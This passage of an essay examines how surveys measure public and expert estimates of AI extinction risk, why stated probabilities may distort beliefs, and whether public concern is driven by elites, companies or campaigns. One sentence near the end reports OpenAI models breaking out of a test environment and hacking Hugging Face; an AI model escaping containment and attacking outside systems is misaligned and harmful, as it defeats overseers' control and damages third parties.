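The same paper points out that random answering can produce a similar pattern. Suppose 90% of respondents say 0.1% and the other 10% pick any number between 0 and 100 at random. The mean is then about 5%, while the median stays at 0.1%. Careless answers could therefore explain a high mean in an AI poll, but the median of 15% in the June 2023 poll would need a cause that affects most respondents.

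#### What shrinkage would do to the gaps between groups

If everyone shrank their answers equally, the beliefs of the experts and superforecasters in the XPT would differ even more than their answers do. With a g of 0.5 and a default of 50%, the experts' 3% would correspond to a belief of about 1 in 1,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 69,000. The gap would grow from a factor of eight to a factor of 66.

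But superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities and may shrink less. If they didn't shrink at all, and the experts had a g of about 0.62, both groups could privately believe 0.38%. The college graduates in the public sample gave 2%, though. To get that from the same belief, they would need a g of 0.70, so they would have to trust their own judgment of AI more than the AI experts trusted theirs. So at least some of the gap is probably a real difference in belief.

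Shrinkage also affects arguments that break extinction into steps. Suppose someone believes that three things must all happen and that each has a 10% chance given the ones before. The chance of all three is then 0.1%. If they state each step as 25%, the result is 1.6%, sixteen times as high. With five steps that each have a 90% chance, the result should be 59%, but stating each as 75% lowers it to 24%. So an estimate made by multiplying shrunken numbers can be too high or too low, depending on whether the steps are unlikely or likely.

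The formula explains less well the drop in answers when the XPT's public survey switched from percentages to odds. If g had stayed at 0.5, the default would have had to fall from 50% to about 1 in 375 billion to produce the second answer, so shrinkage is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

### Overstating a risk and overweighting it

According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, people also give too much weight to small probabilities when making choices, even when they know the probability. For example, someone may know that the chance of losing $1,000 is 1% and still pay $40 to avoid it, although the average loss is only $10. With the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses in 1992, a known chance of 1% gets a weight of about 4%.

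Overstating a small probability and overweighting it are easy to confuse because they produce the same curve. Landy and colleagues note that researchers have used their equation, sometimes with slight changes, for both estimates of proportions and preferences between gambles. The difference matters for AI surveys. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 but writes 3% has overstated it. If they write 1 in 1,000 but want the government to act as if it were 3%, they have overweighted it, or they may care a great deal about what would be lost. An analyst who corrects survey answers for overweighting is correcting for something respondents haven't yet had a chance to do.

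People can also give rare outcomes too little weight. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave some students a description of each gamble, including its probabilities, and had others learn about the gambles by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes. Students who read the descriptions chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, as prospect theory predicts, but those who pressed buttons chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. One reason is that a small sample often leaves out the rare outcome. Someone who tries a gamble 15 times has a 46% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up once in 20 tries on average.

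Nobody has ever experienced extinction caused by AI, so people judging from experience alone can be expected to give it too little weight. A survey question or a newspaper article describes the danger to them, which may lead them to give it too much. This might help explain why so few people think of AI when asked to name likely causes of extinction, but give it a sizeable probability once a pollster has mentioned it. Extinction also differs from a gamble in that, however likely it is, the people around to answer a survey will only ever have seen survival.

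### Scales for small numbers

On a ten-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, 1% is a millimetre from the 0% end and 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from it, about the width of a hair. Around 2000, medical researchers designed a scale to make such small chances easier to mark, with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the lowest part of the line. The magnified part shows 0% to 1% on its own scale, with equal steps for each tenfold change. The researchers tested it on 100 veterans, who estimated the chances of six events on the new scale, two ordinary lines and a "1 in X" scale, then repeated the task about two weeks later.

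The magnifying-glass scale lets people mark a probability as small as 1 in 10,000. In a later trial, undergraduates who used it gave lower estimates than those who used an ordinary scale, as its designers had hoped. But they also gave lower estimates for likely events, when the true chance was well above 1% and there was no reason to go lower. When researchers told them the actual risks, it no longer mattered which scale they used.

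People who don't know the answer seem to take a magnifying glass over the bottom of the line as a hint that the answer is probably there. If a pollster used this design to ask about human extinction from AI, the median would very likely fall, and nobody could tell whether the new number was more accurate or respondents had just followed the hint. A fairer version might magnify both ends of the line, so that someone who believes 99.9% gets as much room as someone who believes 0.1%.

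### Does any of this apply to extinction?

People tend to overestimate rare risks, but this suggests that the public's 15% is too high only if AI extinction is a rare risk, which is what respondents were asked to judge. The students who overestimated deaths from botulism underestimated deaths from heart disease by a factor of about 30. The point where overestimation gave way to underestimation also depended on the reference figure, at roughly 800 deaths a year for students who had read about car accidents and 250 for those who had read about electrocution. The same tendency would make 15% too high if the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and could make it too low if the true chance is 40%.

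With a g of 0.5 and a default of 50%, a stated 15% corresponds to a belief of 3%. Undoing the shrinkage in this way would give a better measure of what the person thinks, but the person may still be wrong. Landy and colleagues could say that people's underlying beliefs about population groups were fairly accurate because a census had counted the groups.

There is also reason to expect the effects to differ in size. People judging a share of the population can draw on a lifetime of examples, however unrepresentative, whereas extinction is a single event. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking affects judgments of probability more than judgments of frequency, which suggests that the wording of a question could matter more for extinction than for causes of death.

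Without knowing the true chance, researchers can still show that people's answers depend on the question's format or are inconsistent with each other. Asking half of the sample how likely humanity is to survive AI wouldn't help much to show this, because Tversky and Koehler found that people's answers for two opposite outcomes usually add up to 100%. Inconsistencies appear when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose someone believes that each of ten separate dangers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, and so gives all ten together just under 1%. With the same g and default as before, this person would state about 3% for each danger, 31% in total, but only 9% when asked about all ten at once.

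A pollster who saw those two figures would know that something was wrong, but not which figure to trust. In this example, both are far above what the person believes. Someone who thinks that AI alone has a 60% chance of ending humanity would state 55%, which is slightly too low, and the pollster couldn't detect the error from that one answer.

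## Do the stated numbers reflect what people believe and want?

When someone in a survey puts the chance of human extinction caused by AI at 15%, the number might be a belief they already had, a figure they made up on the spot, or a way of telling the pollster that AI bothers them. A real belief should fit with the person's other answers, stay roughly the same when someone asks again, and relate somewhat to what the person worries about and wants done. The public's estimates are fairly consistent within a single survey, but they meet the other two criteria much less well.

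### Do the answers fit together?

When one survey asks related questions, people's answers are mostly in the right order. The XPT's college graduates gave a lower median for extinction caused by AI than for extinction from any cause, both in percentages and in odds. In April 2023, more Americans told Rethink Priorities that extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years than within 10. This is an easy test to pass, though, because someone with no view at all can see that 50 years is longer than 10 and give a higher answer.

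The answers are much less consistent across surveys. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans on Prolific for the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next 100 years. The median was 5% both in July 2022 (185 people) and in March 2024 (251 people). In June 2023, the median for extinction from AI alone was 15%. Naming AI in the question probably raises the number. Growing worry is a less likely explanation, because it would have had to subside within nine months.

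Another of Coleman's surveys, from March 2023, fits this explanation. The question gave nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, and the median answer was 12%.

People's percentages also conflict with their rankings. The XPT graduates' median for AI was two-fifths of their median for all causes, which would make AI the most likely or second most likely cause of extinction. But when Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The samples were different, and the ratio of two medians may not match the ratio in a typical person's answers, but I doubt that these two problems explain such a large gap.

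### What happens when someone asks again?

The median answer was 5% in 2018, 2022 and 2024. Each survey had different respondents, and 5 is a popular round number, so the stable median doesn't show that any one person would give the same answer twice.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers some evidence about individuals. It matched each person's answers from before and after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions at the Harvard event of March 2026. Of the 89 people, 61% chose the same probability range both times, 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. The ranges were up to 20 percentage points wide, so smaller changes may not have shown up. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

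People ought to reconsider when they hear new arguments, so these changes don't prove that the first answers were meaningless. It is more worrying when estimates change without new evidence about the danger. In the March 2023 survey, Coleman and colleagues gave some of the 568 participants a 10 to 15 minute course on expected value (the chance of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences), with practice examples such as a volcanic eruption. Their median estimate for human extinction this century was then 5%, compared with 12% in the group that hadn't taken the course, perhaps because the practice made them more careful with small probabilities. The XPT graduates' estimates fell far more when the institute switched to odds and examples.

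A cleaner test would ask the same people the same question a few weeks later, with no talk, course or change of format in between.

### High estimates and little worry

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of American adults worried in their daily lives only a little, or not at all, about the negative effects of AI. About half of adults gave AI at least a 15% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. So at least about 18% of adults gave a chance that high but worried no more than a little.

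The lack of daily worry is only weak evidence that people don't mean their estimates. At a constant yearly risk, 15% by 2100 is about 0.2% a year. That is roughly the chance that a 40-year-old American will die in a given year, and few 40-year-olds think about that every day. People may also see little point in worrying about something they can't influence. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, participants gave governments an average rating of 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens 3.0.

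The ranking is harder to explain away, because people could choose a cause without effort or worry. AI came last of the five specific causes that Rethink Priorities offered in April 2023, behind even pandemics, which 8% chose.

Some people may have hidden their real view to avoid looking silly. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what percentage of other Americans thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people more readily admit an embarrassing opinion when they attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, whereas 9% had expressed that view themselves. The gap could mean that some people held back, but people overestimate the size of almost any small group, so we should expect a guess of about 13% for a group of 9% even if nobody held back.

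Both polls are from 2023, and AI has since become much more prominent in people's minds. By 2026, 34% of the Existential Risk Observatory's American respondents named it as a likely cause of extinction. So probably fewer people now give a high estimate while thinking little about AI. But the 34% doesn't show whether AI has caught up with nuclear war, and people can name a danger in a survey without worrying about it day to day.

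### Agreement with the extinction statement

In June 2023, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked whether they supported the statement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Agreement has varied widely in other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites 70% agreement in a July 2023 poll of US voters and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among people who attended the paper's public event at Harvard, 93% agreed before it started.

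Differences between age groups suggest that agreement did not simply follow from the estimated probability. In the April 2023 poll, the older people were, the less likely they were to think that AI extinction was at all likely, yet the oldest were the most supportive of a pause on some AI research. In June, the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree with the statement.

The reasons people gave for disagreeing help explain this. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 people about the statement and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, that other problems mattered more, appeared in 43% of the younger half's answers and 28% of the older half's. Younger people could therefore think AI extinction more likely than older people do and still consider it a lower priority.

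About 22% of the dissenters said that AI was not a threat yet, and some of them also mentioned more urgent problems. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that we were still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. Reasons like the Siri one depended on what AI could do in 2023, so the same question might get a different mix of reasons today.

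Many people who disagreed with the statement objected mainly to the comparison with nuclear war and may still have wanted governments to do something about AI, so the 26% is a poor measure of opposition to action. The 59% also doesn't measure well how much people would give up for action, because the statement describes AI as a priority without naming anything that would become a lower one.

### How much do people want to prevent extinction?

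Most people want humanity to survive. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. On average, they rated the need to prevent it 6 out of 7. In the July 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, 69% called extinction within 100 years bad, 25% neither good nor bad, and 6.5% good. People in the last two groups could give a high estimate of the risk without being concerned about it.

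People's reasons for wanting to prevent extinction differ from those of many philosophers. Schubert and colleagues asked participants to compare three outcomes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than that between the first and second, because extinction would also rule out all future generations. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States agreed with him. The rest mostly seemed to be thinking of the people who would die.

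When Schubert and colleagues reminded participants that survivors could go on to a long future, 50% of the British and 39% of the Americans judged the last step, from 80% of humanity dying to extinction, to be the greater loss. If that future would also be free of war, crime and sadness, the figures were 77% and 67%. So people can care about future generations, but many don't think of them without a prompt. These people see the death of 80% of humanity as most of the disaster, so a survey that asks only about extinction leaves out much of what worries them.

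#### Does a higher probability mean a higher priority?

In the July 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The same people said how likely extinction would have to be to justify that priority. Their median answer was 30%, and 71% gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. So at least a third of participants must have agreed that reducing the risk should be the top priority even though their estimate of it was below the level they said would justify that.

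Respondents probably agreed with the statement because it sounded right and they didn't have to weigh it against other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group to rank eight issues in March 2024, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

If people set their priorities by comparing the risk with some required level, lowering that level should make them give extinction more weight. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. This made the much larger stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median likelihood they required for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. But when participants weighed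 extinction against five everyday issues on a scale from -3 to +3, the two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The course on expected value didn't change priorities either, although the people who took it gave much lower estimates of the risk. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. I'm not so sure, because the comparison groups in these two experiments, only two months apart, averaged +0.54 and -0.68 on the same scale. One group leaned towards preventing extinction and the other towards the everyday issues. The experiments asked their questions in a different order, which alone may have caused the difference.

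Outside experiments, people's estimates of the risk are weakly linked to the priority they give it. In the 2018 Mechanical Turk survey, people who thought extinction within 100 years was more likely also wanted the government to give it more priority, but the correlation was only 0.18, so one answer accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. For AI, Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction was more likely were more supportive of a pause on some AI research, but the link with support for a federal regulator was not robust. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both.

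People can think a catastrophe is likely and still not want to prevent it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people's beliefs about the end of the world predict whether they want to prevent global threats or ignore them, and that some people expect the world to end in fulfilment of a religious prophecy. Someone who believes God has already decided the outcome could put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and still see no point in regulating AI.

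Most of this research is about extinction in general. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a project that examines how much people think governments should do about extreme hazards, including AI, given other uses for the money.

### Are such probabilities any use for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, even those of experts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

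One way to justify a probability to someone who doubts it is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to human extinction caused by AI has ever happened. Another is to calculate the probability from a model that both sides trust. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a huge one should occur. Nobody has a comparable model of how people will develop and govern AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which others might trust if the forecaster has a good track record.

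A forecaster's track record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of tiny risks, because common scoring rules barely penalize errors in such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. Telling the two apart reliably with the Brier score would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but it would still require about a hundred million. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to answer too high.

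Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the XPT's numbers mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do with AI owes them a justification they can examine, and that a number without a method behind it doesn't provide that justification.

Their essay is about experts and forecasters, but most of it applies even more strongly to the public. The exception is the remark about fretting, since many Americans in June 2023 gave a high number but worried little.

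A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident, as they say they are, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. They answered that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* puts the burden on the other side, arguing that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Better surveys won't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should have to prove their case.

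#### What might survive without exact numbers

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities can be useful even if nobody should take their exact size seriously. The manager argues that policymakers should look at how estimates change, which events would change them, and whether the risk is above the level they are willing to accept. The example given is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters thought 34% likely in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, before it began on 24 February. That question covered only the next year, and forecasters had plenty of daily news to learn from, so the example doesn't show that changes in extinction estimates are equally informative.

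Karger likewise told Rodriguez and Harris that although nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities properly, it is still important to record what different groups say and how they compare. Economists have tracked professional forecasts of inflation since the 1960s, and Karger would like a comparable record for existential risks, so that people in a policy debate can see where they disagree.

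This reply would work if rankings, comparisons between groups and thresholds of concern were reliable even when the numbers themselves were not. The surveys only partly support that assumption.

Rankings are the most reliable of these results. AI came below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids when Americans chose one cause from a list, when Britons chose up to three, and when, as Rethink Priorities found in 2024, Britons named causes without a list. The later rise in the share of Americans who name AI is also informative, because the Existential Risk Observatory kept asking for three causes. But a government can't learn from a ranking how large any of the risks is.

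We can compare groups' answers only if the question distorts them to a similar degree. The XPT's public sample gave answers between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts, but the switch to odds moved the public's answers far below both groups' earlier ones. If the format affects those two groups less, as the Forecasting Research Institute employee suspected, we can't use these numbers to say whether the public is more or less worried than experts.

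Comparing the estimates of people who have thought hard about the subject can be more useful. After the XPT, the institute brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and the other sceptical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. But for a broader set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, which is useful to know even if all four numbers are wrong.

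Thresholds are an unreliable way to judge the public's estimates. In the two American surveys where the median was 5%, about three-quarters of people gave extinction from any cause at least a 1% chance, so the public's estimate would easily pass a 1% threshold. But at least half of the XPT graduates gave 1 in 15 million or less when they answered in odds. The thresholds people set also vary. In the experiment by Coleman and colleagues, two groups differed only in a preceding question about a city. Going by the levels they required, a 15% chance of extinction would be too low to become society's top priority for the typical person in one group, but more than high enough for the typical person in the other.

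Asking people directly about policies is an easier way to find out what they want. In April 2023, between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research in three versions of a YouGov question, and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Polls also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was 55% in a January 2023 poll by Monmouth University and 70% in April. Support differed between polls by up to 10 points for the pause and 15 for the agency, which is a lot for a poll, but supporters outnumbered opponents every time. Politicians can learn this without knowing whether voters put the risk of extinction at 15% or 1 in 30 million.

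## What would it mean for public concern to be elite-driven?

Public concern about AI extinction is elite-driven to the extent that it would be lower if experts, campaigners and AI companies had never warned about it. In Jain's mid-2026 poll, 27% of US voters called extinction from AI likely. If, for example, 12% would have said so without ever hearing a warning, the warnings would account for 15 of the 27 percentage points. Nobody can observe what that share would have been, so people argue about it indirectly, from motives, money and timing.

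Warnings can also draw attention to AI without changing how dangerous people think it is. In 2023, few Americans named AI as a likely cause of extinction, but when a pollster asked about it, their median estimate of the risk was 15%. A campaign could get many more people to name AI without changing that estimate.

Most of the public argument is about why elites give warnings, which is a separate question from whether those warnings make the public more worried. A chief executive's warnings may or may not frighten voters, whether the executive is sincere or cynical.

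### Companies that warn about their own products

Some critics say the warnings are advertising. The blogger Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that existential risk serves as marketing for the AI company Anthropic. The warnings would help sales by implying that a product powerful enough to kill everyone must also be able to do office work. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives an example. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, the same web page contained a warning that there was no going back and a price of $125 per million output tokens.

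Others think the warnings are a distraction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who, in 1953, responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall, the left-leaning news site's founder, finds it bizarre that an industry would call its product essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate us.

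The most politically influential charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for AI legislation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the principles include independent audits, evaluators inside AI laboratories, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one, and possibly government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture" and argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies that make small custom models can't. For example, a $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that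 earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million.

Amodei had already answered an earlier version of this charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions would protect the small custom models Sacks mentioned, but they wouldn't help a new company that wants to build a leading model, because it would face the full costs of complying before it had much revenue.

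Critics can make the capture charge without accusing anyone of lying. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes it "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself.

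Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply to the stronger claim that companies invented the danger. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Many people with no stake in an AI company are also worried. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, over half of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Some people have also been willing to give up a lot of money to warn about the danger. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million.

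This is strong evidence that the fear predates the AI business. It is much weaker evidence about why companies publicise the fear now, since a company can choose which of its sincere beliefs to advertise. It also doesn't show that the public formed its views independently. If anything, the many worried scientists outside the companies are more people the public could have learned from.

The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI. Amodei denied that warnings by him or other AI leaders were the main cause, and told critics the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thought AI companies deserved criticism for not yet delivering the benefits they had promised.

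### Paid campaigns

Another version of the claim is that campaigners and their donors drive public concern. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about what she calls the AI panic, argues in Techdirt's *2024* that $1.6 billion from the effective altruism movement has helped build a network of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she also claims that these groups test which messages will manipulate public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment.

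The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a softer form of the charge after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that well over 100 million people saw. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but describes the resignation as part of a media strategy by a group Coxon had belonged to before working in the industry.

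Some of the money behind public campaigns about AI is easy to trace. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into a campaign for AI regulation, with advertisements in key states. But the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client had offered to pay for a video warning that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had already written the script, including how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder declined the offer.

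But spending doesn't prove that anyone was persuaded. Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion figure covers the whole field, including technical research, which persuades few voters. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements, which featured mothers talking about a child's suicide, could make people want regulation without making them expect extinction. A group that tests messages is also partly looking for what people already believe, since messages that match existing beliefs tend to do best.

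The pro-AI side also pays for messages. 虎嗅网 describes an organisation called Build American AI that offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, but argues that the same accusation applies equally to the people making it. Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety advocates and found that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House produced or amplified much of the criticism. However, some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, and a burst of similar tweets after a big news story doesn't prove coordination.

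### Trusting the people who study it

The public may simply believe scientists who say they are worried, much as it believes doctors about cholesterol. Concern could be elite-driven in this way without anyone deceiving the public.

Amodei comes closest to defending elite-driven concern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that people are worried about AI because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real", then describes public concern in response to his own openness about those risks as democratic accountability working as it should. The first remark suggests that people see the danger for themselves, and the second that they learn about it from people like him. Both could be true, and they fit with his denial that warnings are the *main* cause of concern.

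### How a message becomes an opinion

Political scientists who study elite influence often start from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller used "elites" to mean people who deal with public affairs full-time, such as politicians, journalists, experts and activists. In his account, whether people receive a message depends on how closely they follow the news. They then accept or reject it, and tend to reject messages that conflict with their values, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict, often from the speaker's party. People answer poll questions using whichever accepted messages come to mind, so a recent headline can have a large effect.

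Attention makes people more likely to receive a message and less likely to accept one they disagree with. As a result, moderately attentive people can change their minds the most. Here is an invented example for a message that conflicts with a group's values:

| Attention to the news | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of changing their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
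| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The pattern also depends on whether elites agree. Zaller found that in 1964, when most American leaders supported the Vietnam War, attentive people supported it more than less attentive people did, whether they were hawks or doves. By 1970 leaders had split, and the views of attentive hawks and doves had diverged.

Elites disagree about AI, but not neatly along party lines. Johnston notes that President Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a hoax, and that a few commentators on the left dismiss them as industry hype. Attentive Republicans therefore get a clear cue from their party's leader, while attentive Democrats hear both scientists' warnings and claims that those warnings serve big companies.

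People can also absorb an expert's view without hearing the expert. Studies of American voters in the 1940s found that many got their ideas from acquaintances who followed the news. Asking people whether they have heard AI researchers' warnings would miss this indirect influence.

### Where else the worry could come from

Stories about machines that turn on people are much older than AI companies. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play R.U.R., which introduced the word "robot", robots kill all but one human. News coverage can revive such stories. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up "like the Terminator".

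Direct experience with AI is another possible source of public concern, but it could also reduce concern. People may become more worried after watching an AI agent finish a week's work in an hour, or stop worrying if their assistant can't take down a text message.

People may also distrust technology or the companies that sell it, and so worry about any danger a pollster mentions. Amodei's "crisis of trust" is a version of this explanation.

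Finally, people can think through the risk for themselves. The novelist Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines were developing so much faster than living things that they would eventually rule over us. Someone without a computer science degree can see why building something cleverer than themselves might be dangerous, or object that people could switch it off.

### What each account predicts

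| Main source of concern | When concern rises | Link with attention | Link with trust | Party division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' warnings | After executives speak | Higher among people who follow technology news | Higher among people who trust AI companies | Small until party leaders take sides |
| Paid campaigns | After the advertising starts, mainly where it runs | Higher among people who saw the advertisements or paid posts | Weak, if the speakers seem to be ordinary people | Small while the sponsor stays hidden |
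| Deference to scientists | After scientists' warnings reach the news | Higher among people who know what scientists have said | Higher among people who trust scientists | Follows any party gap in trust in scientists |
| Fiction | Long before the recent warnings | Higher among people who know the stories, whether or not they follow the news | Weak | Small |
| Direct experience | As people use AI, or after an incident affects them | Users differ from non-users | Weak | Small |
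| General distrust | When trust in technology companies falls | Weak | Higher among people who distrust companies | Follows any party gap in that distrust |
| Independent reasoning | When AI visibly improves | Could go either way among people who have thought about it | Weak | Small |

Trust in AI companies may distinguish these accounts better than timing does. People who trust the companies should worry more than others if worry comes from the companies' warnings, and less if it comes from distrust. The test is imperfect because people may believe a company they distrust when it warns about its own product.

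Timing is harder to interpret because warnings, incidents and better AI systems tend to arrive together. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Coxon resigned in September, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) a few days later. Someone who became worried that month could have been reacting to the warnings or to the incident that helped prompt them. The public might also influence elites, if executives speak up because voters are already anxious.

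One person's concern may have several sources. Someone may get the idea of an AI catastrophe from a film, take it seriously because a scientist does, and start to think it could happen soon after using a chatbot.

### What agreement can prove

The median college graduate in the XPT put the chance of human extinction from AI at 2%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The graduates may have learned their answer from experts, but the two groups could also have reached similar estimates independently.

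Suppose you start out thinking that deference and independent judgement are equally likely, and that agreement this close would occur with probability 0.6 under deference and 0.5 under independent judgement. By Bayes' rule, the probability of deference after seeing the agreement is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 55%

The agreement has moved you by only five percentage points. To move you to 75%, it would have to be three times as likely under deference as under independent judgement.

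I chose 0.6 and 0.5 for illustration, but there are good reasons to think the two values are close. People who defer to experts may never have heard the experts' number, so deference doesn't guarantee agreement. People who have never heard of the experts still use the same percentage scale and the same round numbers. If each group's median were equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, the medians would be the same or next to each other in that list 62.5% of the time by chance.

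The XPT's second round suggests that the scale contributed. People who had learned from experts that the risk was about 3% should have answered about 1 in 33 when the institute asked for odds. Instead, at least half of the graduates gave 1 in 30 million or less. They may have picked up a general sense of danger from experts, but most can't have been relying on the experts' number.

### What a gap can prove

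In June 2023, the median American gave AI extinction a 15% chance, while the median researcher in ESPAI that autumn gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. Deference to the median researcher doesn't explain this gap very well, but the public rarely hears from typical researchers and instead hears from people like Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Alexander gives Hinton's estimate as between 10% and 50%.

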